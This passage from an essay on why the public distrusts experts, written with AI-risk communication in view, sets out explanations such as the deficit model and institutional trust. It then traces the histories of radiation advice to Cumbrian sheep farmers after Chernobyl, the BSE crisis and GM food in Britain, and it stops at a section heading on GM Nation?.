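# Public trust in technologists and closed technical knowledge: what past controversies and experiments teach about communicating AI risk

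## Why people distrust experts: the main explanations and how to test them

People take medicines, cross bridges and eat processed food because they trust specialists whose work they could not check, and mostly they do it without a second thought. In some famous cases, though, a large part of the public has refused to trust the specialists, as with nuclear power from the 1970s and genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s. Sociologists, psychologists and political scientists have studied such disputes for about half a century, asking why, if experts know more than other people, other people do not believe them.

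The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable models and know things about them that outsiders cannot check. Some of this knowledge concerns AI risk, the harm that AI may cause, which ranges from errors, fraud and job loss to catastrophe and loss of human control.

One popular explanation is that technical knowledge stays inside closed groups whose members explain it badly, so outsiders come to distrust both the technology and its makers. That may be right, but it combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

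### Closed expertise

Closed expertise, often called a silo, is technical knowledge that outsiders cannot reach or check. Specialisation is the most innocent cause. Specialists write for each other, and their language drifts away from everyone else's. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, ran readability formulas, which estimate how hard a text is to read, over 709,577 abstracts that 123 scientific journals published between 1881 and 2015. The abstracts grew steadily harder, and general scientific jargon grew with them. (The formulas do not measure whether any actual reader understood.)

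Governments deliberately keep some technical knowledge secret. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, recounts how British authorities covered up much about a 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. Companies also withhold knowledge for profit. A company may own the test data, recipe or computer code, and hiding them from rivals usually means hiding them from everyone else. Jargon, official secrecy and commercial ownership therefore need different remedies. A glossary can explain jargon but doesn't give the public access to classified files, and declassifying those files wouldn't release a company's test results.

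When technical knowledge is closed, people have to depend on the experts who hold it, so trust matters. Closure alone does not cause distrust, though. Hardly any passengers can read an aircraft's maintenance log, yet people still fly.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone's word or conduct without being able to check it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust in terms of vulnerability. A person who trusts has something to lose and accepts that risk whether or not she can monitor the other party. The paper also separates trust from cooperation. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she does not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for cheating, or because she has no alternative. So heavy use of a technology is weak evidence that its users trust the people who make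 it.

A person or institution is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on because it is competent, honest and cares about the people affected. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), written with Bardrick, the philosopher Onora O'Neill illustrates the difference between trust and trustworthiness with Bernie Madoff, the American financier who cheated hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. Nobody, she points out, would suggest that more trust would have helped his clients. Her aim is well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, so "how can we raise trust?" is the wrong question to start from.

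O'Neill also doubts that transparency is enough, because people with little time or background may be unable to find, follow or judge a published document. Candour is more specific than transparency and means voluntarily telling the public uncertain or unfavourable facts.

### Explanation one: people lack knowledge

The best-known statement of this view is *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), a report by a working group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The group argued that hostility or indifference to science weakens a country's industry, and that better public understanding would improve public and private decisions. Their idea of understanding included the methods and limits of science as well as its facts, and above all a feel for risk. They observed that a 1 in 100,000 chance of deformity from a whooping-cough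 vaccine caused considerable concern, while parents with a known genetic risk would often accept a 1 in 10 chance of having a child with an abnormality. Some people seemed to demand that a nuclear plant be free of risk, which is impossible. The group told scientists they had a duty to explain their work simply and without condescension.

Critics later called this way of thinking the deficit model. It holds that people reject a technology because they lack knowledge, so more information will bring acceptance. The label only partly fits the Bodmer group. They wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus about the best answer", and left society to decide whether an end justifies its means. But they also noticed that Americans who knew more about science were keener on funding it, and took this as a reason to explain science better. That inference is shaky, because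 people who already like science may be more likely to learn about it.

The group had little useful evidence. Nearly all the surveys of adults it could find measured attitudes rather than understanding, and nearly everyone who sent it evidence worked professionally with science. These witnesses all agreed that the public understood too little.

The argument can go wrong in the vaccine comparison. A parent may calculate both risks correctly and still weigh them differently, because one comes from an official programme she has to trust and the other comes with having a child she wants.

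### Explanation two: people doubt the institutions

In a 1992 paper that grew out of interviews with Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, Wynne argued that people respond to risk information by judging from experience whether the institutions in charge deserve belief. He accepted that the public is ignorant of much science, as scientists are outside their own fields, but he objected to treating that ignorance as the explanation for opposition.

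Wynne's model case is nuclear power in the 1970s. Experts then distinguished the "real" risk, which they calculated, from the "perceived" risk, which they attributed to a frightened public. But according to Wynne's *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), the calculated risk covered only deaths from radiation in a plant's routine discharges. It left out long-term waste, uranium mining, plutonium and weapons, civil liberties, and how many more plants would follow. Telling someone worried about waste that routine emissions were less dangerous than cycling did not address her concern. She could reasonably conclude that the experts had not listened, and learning more could lower her trust.

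This line of thought reached the British Parliament in 2000, when a House of Lords committee published a report titled *Science and Society*. Wynne was one of the committee's two specialist advisers. By then, mad cow disease (BSE) had badly shaken confidence in official scientific advice. Presenting the report to the House, the committee member Lord Jenkin said that, paradoxically, there was "a crisis of trust" even though the public had a clear appetite for popular science and recognised the benefits of technology (Hansard, 2001). The committee thought that people who seem to reject science may really be objecting to experts who reduce a wider question to its scientific part. It recommended openness by regulators and a two-way exchange with the public instead of one-way instruction. The government accepted the main points and almost all of the 26 recommendations, but it refused to create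 a separate funding stream to reward scientists who talk to the public.

The new approach was called public engagement. Properly used, the term means a two-way exchange in which the public's questions and values can change what experts or policymakers do, so a public meeting held after the decision does not qualify, even if officials listen.

In *The March of Unreason* (2005), the politician Dick Taverne criticised the Lords report for reflecting a postmodern belief that scientists' work should be judged by their motives and values. The passage Jenkin quoted gives that charge little support, since in it the committee asked for the scientific questions to be treated seriously alongside the others. The older view also had support within the committee's own ranks. Lord Winston, who chaired the parent committee, spoke directly after Jenkin and said that people's objections to science are often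 greater at first than after someone has clearly explained the issues.

By 2006 Wynne had concluded that institutions kept abandoning the deficit model and then reinventing it, and he listed five versions. The tomato and the promise to feed the hungry are his examples, and the other examples are made up.

| Version | What the public supposedly lacks | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Knowledge of scientific facts | Shoppers object to a GM tomato, and the seller replies that ordinary tomatoes contain genes too. |
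| II | Trust in science, which more information, openness or explanation of motives will restore | Residents object to a waste incinerator, and the operator sends a brochure about how much its staff care. |
| III | A grasp of how science works, so that people wrongly expect certainty or zero risk | A patient asks who will deal with side effects that nobody foresaw, and an official replies that nothing in life is risk-free. |
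| IV | The insight that "real" science bears no responsibility for its uses | A neighbour asks a chemist about pesticide in the river, and he replies that he does research and farmers do the spraying. |
| V | Knowledge of the benefits | Villagers ask who will own a new seed, and the company replies that it will help feed the starving. |

Most of these replies could be true, but each answers a different question from the one people asked and lets the speaker avoid discussing his own institution.

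Version III is the one scientists find most natural. Robert May, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, wrote of an "erroneous expectation that life can be 'risk-free'". Wynne calls the claim that the public expects zero risk a myth with almost no evidence behind it. He reads interview research as showing that people take for granted that science cannot foresee everything. They want officials to admit this, plan for surprises, and let others question why anyone wants the technology. He suggests that people who do demand zero risk may be expressing a complete lack of trust in whoever manages it. Wynne dates his five versions from about 1990, but the Bodmer group had already described version III in 1985, including the complaint about absolute safety.

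He is especially critical of version II, because public engagement can become another form of it. A British policy paper of 2004 called for early public debate so that technologies would not later "be held back by public scepticism". Officials who hold a dialogue for that purpose have decided the outcome in advance.

Wynne's explanation also has a weakness. He describes the faulty culture of scientific institutions as invisible to the people inside it, so a scientist's disagreement with him can be taken as further evidence that he is right. Researchers can test his explanation only by turning it into predictions about which institutions the public will distrust, and when.

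### Explanation three: people want different things

Some disputes would continue even if people were fully informed and institutions worked perfectly. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator may understand the technology well, think its makers are honest, and still oppose it.

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argues that more research can intensify a dispute. Because nature is complex, different disciplines find different true facts, and each side picks the facts that suit its aims. He asks readers to imagine that experts, instead of the courts, had settled the American presidential election of 2000. The certified margin in Florida was 537 votes, and machines had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted. Statisticians, engineers and psychologists could have studied those ballots for years, but they could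 not have produced a total without a rule for what counts as a valid vote, and the choice of rule could decide the winner. The legal process finished in 36 days, and the public broadly accepted the result because it accepted the procedure. Sarewitz concludes that people must argue out the underlying values politically before science can help.

New facts can settle some disputes but not others. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke contrasts a group in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming with the same group deciding whether to permit abortion in their community. Everyone wants to survive the tornado, so information about its path is enough to decide what to do, whereas no new fact will bring the two sides on abortion together. A reviewer in *American Scientist* (2008) objected that the boundary moves, since research on climate change, for example, turned some habits of consumption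 from a matter of taste into a matter of consequences. The objection seems right, so any classification of a dispute is provisional.

Wynne and Sarewitz agree on a good deal, including that experts often present value choices as technical ones, but they disagree about what institutions could achieve by behaving better. Wynne says that people who worry about unforeseen effects typically set conditions that an institution could meet, rather than wanting the technology stopped. If Sarewitz is right, honest institutions would still face opponents, and only a political settlement would end the dispute.

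### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation has different observable consequences. If lack of knowledge is the cause, people who learn more should object less, whoever teaches them. If doubt about institutions is the cause, attitudes should follow an institution's record, and the same sentence should persuade people when it comes from one source but not another. If values or interests are the cause, well-informed people should still disagree, roughly according to who gains and who loses. A person can have all three reasons at once. Distrust can also cause lack of knowledge, because someone who distrusts a company has little reason to read its explanations.

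A test also needs a clear outcome, but researchers often conflate understanding (what people correctly know), concern (how worried they are), support (which policies they favour) and trust. Suppose a hospital announces that its AI system for reading X-rays misses 3 tumours in every 100. A patient who had assumed that it never missed any now understands more and worries more. She wants a doctor to check every scan, but she may trust the hospital more for volunteering the figure. Her neighbour, who had assumed that it missed half, also understands more but worries less. Their average concern may be unchanged, in which case a researcher who measured only that would wrongly conclude that the announcement had no effect.

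Each kind of evidence has gaps. Case histories trace events in order and record what people say in their own words, but historians write up the disputes where trust broke down and seldom the secretive projects that nobody minded. Documents can show what an institution knew and when it told the public, but not what it never wrote down or released, or how the public reacted. Surveys can measure opinion across a whole country, but the results depend on the wording. In one American survey of the early 1980s, as the Royal Society group noted, 74% thought the benefits of scientific research had outweighed the harms, while in a different poll 56% agreed that science and technology "do as much harm as good". Experiments are better than surveys at separating cause from effect. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers, so a difference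 larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. But participants usually read for only a few minutes about an institution with which they may have no history, and Wynne thinks that history is what matters. A citizen panel, in which a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations, allows days of thought, but it involves very few people and makes them unlike the public they came from.

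## Case history: radiation advice to Cumbrian sheep farmers

Wynne's argument that people judge scientific advice by the record of the institution behind it draws heavily on one case. Farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, graze sheep on open uplands called fells. The Sellafield nuclear site, formerly Windscale, is on the coast below. In May 1986 rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the fells, and government scientists gave the farmers confident advice that proved wrong. Many farmers then refused to believe the same scientists about where the caesium had come from.

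### The fire of 1957

In October 1957 a Windscale reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons caught fire. It released radioactive iodine and caesium over much of the land that Chernobyl fallout would reach 29 years later, and nearby farmers had to pour away their milk for several weeks. An inquiry led by Sir William Penney interviewed 37 people and finished its report on 26 October. In November the government published a White Paper (an official statement) based on the inquiry's work, but it kept the report itself secret until January 1988, according to the introduction to a later reprint, *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

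The files released that month showed that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had ordered a rewrite and told his Cabinet that publishing the original would not be in the public interest. Officials tried to recover every copy, but they shared the findings with an American atomic energy team. According to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, Britain's Atomic Energy Authority said that the government had worried more about losing nuclear cooperation with the United States than about the British public.

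Ministers denied that the government had hidden anything important. The energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told MPs that the files held nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire, and that the government had published four White Papers within a year of it (Hansard, 1988). He may have been right about the files, but the people living beside the plant could not have known that, because the government alone decided which version they could read.

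Wynne reports no open hostility from the farmers after the fire, and most of them stayed out of a 1977 public inquiry into a major expansion of Sellafield. The site employed about 5,000 people, including farmers' relatives and neighbours.

### From "no risk" to an indefinite ban

The Chernobyl cloud reached Britain on 2 May 1986. Four days later the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told the House of Commons that the government had assessed its effects and that "none presents a risk to health in the United Kingdom" (Hansard 1986). Two MPs asked about caesium, which stays radioactive far longer than the iodine that dominated the early news. Baker told one that monitoring would detect the longer-lived substances. He said the increase so far was small, but more contaminated rain fell the next day.

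Baker was talking about human health and was probably close to the truth. He conceded a "very small additional risk" to any one person. But his statement did not warn hill farmers that their lambs might exceed an official limit and become unsaleable without being dangerous to eat.

That happened within days. On 13 May the agriculture ministry found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the action limit of 1,000 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). These figures come from *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026), a history by a radiation-protection specialist who later worked on alternatives to the restrictions. The minister, Michael Jopling, heard of a lamb above the limit on 22 May, and the ministry published the reading in a press notice on 30 May (Hansard, 1986). Jopling told MPs in a written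 answer that he held off on restrictions because the affected lambs were not due for sale until autumn, and acted when tests showed that some contaminated lambs were already reaching the market.

On 20 June Jopling banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, while assuring the Commons that food in the shops was safe. The emergency order was to last 21 days, and scientists confidently expected contamination to be back under the limit by then. Instead the government extended the ban, and on 24 July made it indefinite. Across the United Kingdom the restrictions covered about 9,800 farms and more than 4 million sheep, roughly a fifth of the national flock. The number of restricted farms in Cumbria fell from about 500 to 150 within three months, then stopped falling.

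### Why the forecast failed

The biology behind the three-week estimate was partly sound. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram that ate only clean grass would fall below the limit after a week and reach about 450 after three.

Scientists wrongly expected the grass to grow back clean because they had learned how caesium behaves by studying alkaline clay soils in the lowlands. There, rain washes the caesium off the leaves and into the ground, where it binds chemically to the clay. Roots cannot take it up again, so the sheep receive only one dose.

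Caesium stays chemically mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the fells. Roots draw it up into new grass, which the sheep eat, and the level in their bodies settles where intake balances excretion instead of dropping towards zero. Howard and Beresford (1989), in *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem*, followed this process on a west Cumbrian farm from July 1986. Caesium levels in the sheep fell when they came down to enclosed pasture and rose when they went back up. Ewes on the fell had higher levels in the summer of 1987 than in the previous autumn.

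Wynne writes that researchers had studied peaty upland soil before, but only for erosion and for how deep material sank into it. Some ecologists told his team that they had known caesium would persist and had warned the government, but that its physics-oriented advisers ignored them. Wynne treats who knew what as unresolved. If the ecologists were right, the government's advisers were cut off from other scientists as well as from farmers.

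The corrected model still left questions open. According to edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected*, a paper in *Nature* in May 2000 found that caesium already locked into soil could come loose again. Contamination in plants, water and young fish had once taken one to four years to halve, but was now taking six to thirty. At the time, 389 British farms were still under restriction.

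### What the advice cost

A three-week ban in June would have done little harm, since few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. An indefinite ban threatened farmers with ruin because a hill farm has very little valley grass. The farmer must sell the year's lambs before they eat all the grass, or the breeding ewes go hungry and the next year's lambs suffer too.

In August the government introduced a scheme called Mark and Release. Ministry staff held a radiation counter against each live sheep and painted a mark on any that exceeded the limit. The farmer could sell a marked sheep, but nobody could slaughter it until its caesium had fallen below the limit. Prices for marked sheep collapsed. Many lowland farmers bought them cheaply, kept them on clean pasture until they passed the test, and sold them at a large profit.

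Scientists still believed that levels would soon fall, and they advised the hill farmers to hold on to their lambs. Farmers who did so paid for extra feed, disrupted their breeding cycles, and lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period. A farmer who trusted the official advice could end up worse off than one who ignored it. Hansard (1991) records that the government had paid more than £8 million in compensation by April 1991.

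Some of the advice also showed that the experts knew little about hill farming. They recommended keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, which one farmer said would "be reduced to a desert in days". An official expected radiation levels to drop once the sheep were eating bought-in fodder and gave straw as an example. A farmer told the interviewers that sheep do not eat straw and that hearing such things made his hair stand on end.

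The bentonite trials are Wynne's main example of experts ignoring local knowledge. Scientists tested whether spreading bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, on pasture would keep caesium out of the sheep. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of the clay. The farmers warned them that fell sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead and later, in Wynne's account, quietly abandoned the trials for this reason.

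The published results make that vindication less certain. Beresford, Lamb and colleagues (1989), in *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs*, found that ewes on repeatedly treated pasture ate 39% less grass and lost 18% of their body weight. Wynne notes in his references that the paper attributes the losses to the bentonite and overlooks the fences. But if the untreated sheep were fenced in too, as his description implies, fencing cannot explain a loss seen in only one treatment group. Perhaps sheep dislike grass covered in clay. The farmers may still have been right that penning harms fell sheep, and the scientists should have discussed it with them.

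### Why many farmers blamed Sellafield

The most contaminated remaining area was a crescent of hills near Sellafield. Many farmers concluded that much or all of the caesium had come from Sellafield.

Scientists replied that they could identify the source. Nuclear fuel produces caesium-137 and caesium-134, and caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises as the material ages. It was about 2 to 1 in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about 10 to 1 in typical, older material from Sellafield. At public meetings, the scientists presented the result as clear proof that Chernobyl was to blame. They later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The method should have allowed for a mixture of sources, because a sample with equal amounts of caesium-137 from a fresh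 and an old source has a ratio of about 3.3 to 1, which matches neither pattern.

So the farmers who said that some of the caesium "was here before" were right. One had noticed that steam from the cooling towers met the hillsides just where the hot spots were, but that does not show that the steam carried caesium. A better argument was that the same experts, sounding just as sure, had already been wrong twice, first in saying there would be no effects and then in saying the restrictions would last three weeks, and had never admitted either mistake. A farmers' union representative told the interviewers: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

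Farmers who watched the scientists work on their farms found the confident public statements harder to believe. Readings varied over short distances, and sheep jumped about when someone held a counter to their hindquarters. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, but only three failed when the person monitoring them took the measurements again.

Farmers also asked the ministry for caesium measurements taken on the fells before Chernobyl. The ministry first referred them to a document with figures from after the accident, and then to older figures from the coast. Nisbet states that nobody had measured the nearby uplands, and to be candid, the ministry needed to tell them so. Because it did not, farmers were left to explain the missing figures as either a cover-up or negligence, and some suspected that the authorities had deliberately avoided looking.

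When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the caesium ratios, many started talking about 1957. Wynne's team did not at first recognise this as an answer. The farmers meant that they had no reason to believe a claim they could not check from authorities who had withheld information from them before. Few said so in public. Some had family at the plant, and they refused to voice their doubts to journalists.

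### The next 26 years

Farmers' relations with some experts improved. They came to rely on the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a research body with a local laboratory, and found its scientists open about uncertainty and willing to listen. Farmers also helped the ministry's monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. According to Nisbet, their distrust of central government never went away.

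In 1997 radiation specialists presented the farmers and other interested groups with alternatives to Mark and Release, including clean feed, better upland pasture, testing at markets, and capsules of Prussian blue, a compound that stops the gut absorbing caesium. The farmers or the other groups rejected many of these, partly because they would harm protected landscapes or the natural image of hill lamb, and the scheme stayed as it was.

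By 2012 the restrictions covered 8 farms in Cumbria and 327 in north Wales. In *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls*, a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, Wearne (2012) estimated that even people who ate a lot of lamb from these farms would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year. The usual reference level for such long-term exposure is 1 millisievert. The agency lifted the last controls on 1 June 2012.

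Some farmers, mostly Welsh, objected. They accepted that the meat was safe but feared that shoppers would not understand why lamb above 1,000 becquerels could now go on sale. Wearne explains that officials had used this limit to cap the total dose people might receive when millions of sheep were contaminated, not to separate safe meat from unsafe, as many people thought. The misunderstanding is understandable, because for 26 years sheep above the limit had been marked with paint while those below it went to the butcher. The agency received no complaints from consumers.

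### How well the explanation holds up

Wynne's evidence comes from more than 50 interviews of one to two hours with farmers, farmers' wives, officials, scientists and others, and from visits to markets and public meetings. These methods are good for learning how people reason but weaker for establishing what caused their distrust, especially in a district with such an unusual history.

Wynne believes that distrust had built up quietly since the 1957 Windscale fire and that Chernobyl brought it into the open. This is hard to confirm because his team spoke to the farmers after 1986, and the secret papers about the fire made the news in January 1988, around the time of the research. The farmers may have thought little about the fire until the failed forecast gave them a reason to reinterpret it. In either case, the old secrecy damaged the later advice, but only Wynne's explanation implies that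 a quiet public may already be distrustful.

Wales offers a natural but imperfect comparison. It received the same mistaken forecast and had about three times as many restricted farms as England. It had not had a Windscale fire, though it did have a nuclear power station at Trawsfynydd. Wynne's study covered only Cumbria, but two Welsh farmers complained to the BBC in 2011 that they had expected the problem to last weeks or months, and that the government was slow to grasp how serious it was. The failed forecast was evidently enough to cause resentment in Wales, but it is unclear whether it was enough to make people suspect a cover-up.

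The biologist Lewis Wolpert doubted that the case had much to do with science. His *Woolly thinking in the field* (Times Higher Education, 1996) reviewed *Misunderstanding Science?*, a book co-edited by Wynne that includes the Cumbrian study. Wolpert asked whether the case was "much more than a typical local authority conflict" and why there were no interviews with scientists. He was mistaken about the interviews, at least for the 1992 paper, whose notes list scientists among the people interviewed. But that paper quotes farmers at length and no scientist directly, so readers get one side of the dispute.

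His first point is harder to dismiss, because remote officials can annoy people even when no science is involved. The farmers trusted the scientists at the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology more than the ministry, so they were not rejecting science as such. They said they valued the institute's openness about uncertainty, which is what Wynne's explanation predicts. But its scientists also lived in the area and understood hill farming, so we cannot separate the effect of their candour from the effect of their being neighbours in this case.

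Nisbet, a specialist in radiation protection, agrees with most of Wynne's criticism. She writes that officials gave false reassurance because they assumed that ordinary people could not handle uncertainty. She relies largely on Wynne's research for the early years, so her agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Were the farmers experts?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) argued that the Cumbrian farmers were experts without certificates. Few people know how sheep use a fell, and the farmers had learned it through years of specialised work. Other scholars had taken the case as proof of "lay expertise", the idea that ordinary people hold technical knowledge that scientists lack. Collins and Evans called the term a contradiction, since a layman is by definition not an expert. The case therefore shows two groups of specialists failing to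 combine their knowledge, and provides no evidence about the technical abilities of the general public.

Collins and Evans use a thought experiment in which London financiers buy all the farms just before the accident and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers own the sheep and have a right to a say in what happens to them, but they know nothing useful about the bentonite trial, while the farmers know as much as before. Collins and Evans conclude that a stake in a decision and expertise about it are different grounds for taking part.

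Collins and Evans also distinguish knowing enough to contribute to a field from knowing enough to hold an informed conversation with its specialists. The farmers could contribute, but they could not put their points in terms the scientists would accept, and the scientists made little effort to learn from them. They suggest that an intermediary might have helped, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself.

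Crediting the farmers with long experience of sheep on "mildly radioactive grassland" seems to go too far. Nobody can see or smell caesium, and without measurements from the fells the farmers could not have learned how it behaved there. They were experts on grass, sheep and markets, but on the source of the caesium they were intelligent outsiders with good reasons for suspicion.

In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, Wynne (2008) said he had claimed that "publics know better than you think they do" and that they know some relevant things better, but never that the public knows better than scientists. He thought the argument about who counts as an expert missed his main point, which was about who decides what the question is. Technical questions may need specialists, but any citizen is qualified to help decide which questions matter, and institutions often make that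 decision in advance by treating an issue as one of risk alone.

Both positions fit part of the Cumbrian evidence. The advice about straw and valley grass reflected a failure to consult specialists, which Collins and Evans's remedy would have addressed. Consulting the farmers about sheep would not have resolved their distrust over Sellafield, because they wanted to know whether the authorities had been honest with them for thirty years, and the scientists answered by citing a ratio of isotopes.

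## Case history: mad cow disease and genetically modified food in Britain

In November 1986, vets at the agriculture ministry's laboratory in Weybridge identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. For years ministers assured people that British beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that it had probably given ten people a fatal disease. GM soya arrived in British food a few months later. The evidence only partly supports the common view that the beef scandal caused the hostility to GM food.

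### How "most unlikely" became "safe"

Cattle caught BSE from feed that contained the ground-up remains of other cattle. The government banned such feed in July 1988 and soon began to slaughter visibly sick animals. But infected cattle can look healthy for years, so many were still slaughtered for beef. Nobody knew whether people could catch the disease. Ministers put that question to four scientists led by Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, and the group reported in February 1989.

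Southwood's group had no direct evidence on whether BSE could infect people. Diseases of this family can incubate in people for decades, so the absence of human cases in 1989 meant little. The group reasoned from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. British people had eaten sheep with scrapie for two centuries without apparent harm, and BSE appeared to be scrapie that had crossed into cattle through their feed. If so, it would probably be harmless to people too. The group judged it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. They also advised manufacturers to keep certain cattle organs out of baby food.

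The weak step was the assumption that a disease still threatens the same species after it moves to a new host. Southwood's warning covered the possibility that this was wrong, but officials and ministers mostly quoted the estimate without the warning.

The BSE Inquiry (2000), which the government later set up, summed up the official message in three statements: there was "no evidence" that humans could catch BSE, BSE was "most unlikely" to pose any risk to them, and it was "safe to eat beef". These would have sounded like one claim to a shopper. "No evidence" was true, but mainly because it was too early for anyone to have found any. "Most unlikely" was Southwood's estimate without his warning. "Safe to eat beef" was a promise that depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous tissue from every carcass.

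In November 1989 the government banned cattle brain, spinal cord and several other organs from human food. The ban was probably the most important thing it did to protect people, yet it played down how much the ban mattered for public health. Slaughterhouse workers heard the same reassurances as everyone else and had little reason to take special care. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses. Until December 1995, processors could also use machines to strip the remaining meat from cattle backbones for cheap meat products.

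In May 1990 vets reported a brain disease similar to BSE in a pet cat. Nobody had ever seen scrapie in a cat, which made the comparison between BSE and scrapie less convincing, but officials reassured the public more firmly. The Chief Medical Officer said that everyone could eat beef safely. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press.

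The BSE epidemic in cattle peaked in 1992, with more than 36,000 confirmed cases. Early in 1996, doctors at the national surveillance unit in Edinburgh recognised a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a brain disease that is always fatal, in unusually young patients. On 20 March the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had contracted vCJD, probably through exposure to BSE. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

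### What the Phillips inquiry found

The inquiry began work in January 1998 under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. Its terms of reference required it to consider what people had known at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* described its 16-volume report as an indictment of a culture of secrecy.

Phillips and his colleagues certainly found secrecy. In the first half of 1987 the State Veterinary Service, the ministry's own vets, kept the new disease out of the public eye, and this slowed the collection of data on how far it had spread. Hansard (2001) records the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, telling MPs that his predecessors had known since 24 February 1988 that civil servants were worried about human health, and had not told the public. (Brown's predecessors belonged to the rival party, but he was relying on the inquiry's findings.)

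But the inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed that the risk to humans was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. Phillips called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because the public felt betrayed in 1996 and stopped believing what the government said about risk. He also found that officials enforced the safety measures less rigorously because they believed the risk was remote, so the reassurance may have increased the danger as well as hidden it.

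The verdict implies that officials can be honest without being candid. A minister who sincerely thinks beef is safe does not lie by saying so, but a parent deciding whether to buy burgers in 1990 would have wanted to know about Southwood's warning and the doubts inside the ministry. In Cumbria, the same ministry had publicly stated a provisional estimate with confidence, also without evident intent to deceive.

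Phillips recommended openness because he thought that food scares thrive when people believe the government is hiding something, and that people respond sensibly when officials discuss their doubts in public. The inquiry could not test this. Beef sales fell steeply after Dorrell's statement, which could be seen as the panic the government had feared, but shoppers were reacting to the collapse of years of assurances as well as to the risk. Nobody can know how they would have taken a frank warning in 1990.

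### GM food as a question of safety

British regulators treated GM food as a safety question for specialists. A company sent its data to the Advisory Committee on Novel Foods and Processes, which compared the new food with its ordinary counterpart and looked for new toxins, allergens or nutritional changes. Another committee judged whether growing a GM crop would harm the environment. If the experts found no important difference or danger, ministers could approve the product.

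Neither committee had the job of asking whether Britain needed the product. Wynne argues that regulators assumed the product had a benefit because a company wanted to sell it. The government did appoint an ethics committee under John Polkinghorne, a physicist and priest, which reported in 1993. It concentrated on objections to eating genes copied from humans or from animals that some religions forbid as food. Wynne thinks such exercises deepen mistrust when officials decide for themselves what counts as an ethical concern, because people often object to private companies setting research priorities.

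The first GM food in British supermarkets sold well. In February 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway introduced a purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and shoppers kept buying it through the beef crisis. But that autumn American exporters shipped Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant GM soya mixed with the ordinary crop, so British shoppers could not tell which of the many processed foods made with soya contained the GM kind.

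Researchers who let people talk freely about GM food heard questions that the committees had never considered. The largest such project in Europe was PABE, which Claire Marris and colleagues, including Wynne, carried out for the European Commission with 55 focus groups in five countries. Participants asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit and who had made the decision. They asked who would be responsible for unforeseen harm, and whether regulators had enough power to monitor large companies. They also asked why nobody had told them about GM ingredients before the food went on sale.

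Most of these questions are outside the scope of a safety assessment. Even if GM rapeseed oil is exactly as safe as ordinary oil, an organic farmer may lose his premium price when pollen from a neighbour's GM field reaches his crop, and toxicologists cannot say who should compensate him. Focus groups are small and a moderator can steer them, so they show that people had such questions but not how many did. Their findings are still hard to reconcile with the view that opponents simply misunderstood genetics. Surveys did find plenty of misunderstanding. In one that Wynne cites, more than 30% of Europeans appeared to think that only GM tomatoes contain genes. Whether correcting such errors changes attitudes is a separate question, which surveys can examine better than case histories.

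Wynne also argues that the supposedly objective definition of risk kept changing under public pressure. The history of British field trials supports him. Critics, including the government's own wildlife advisers, objected that regulators had considered whether a GM plant was harmful but not the effects of how farmers would spray it. From 1999 the government paid for large trials of the weedkillers that farmers would use with GM crops. The results, published in October 2003, showed fewer weeds, seeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in fields of the conventional crops, and more in GM maize. The critics had identified a real effect that the original assessment would have missed.

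### What GM Nation? did and found

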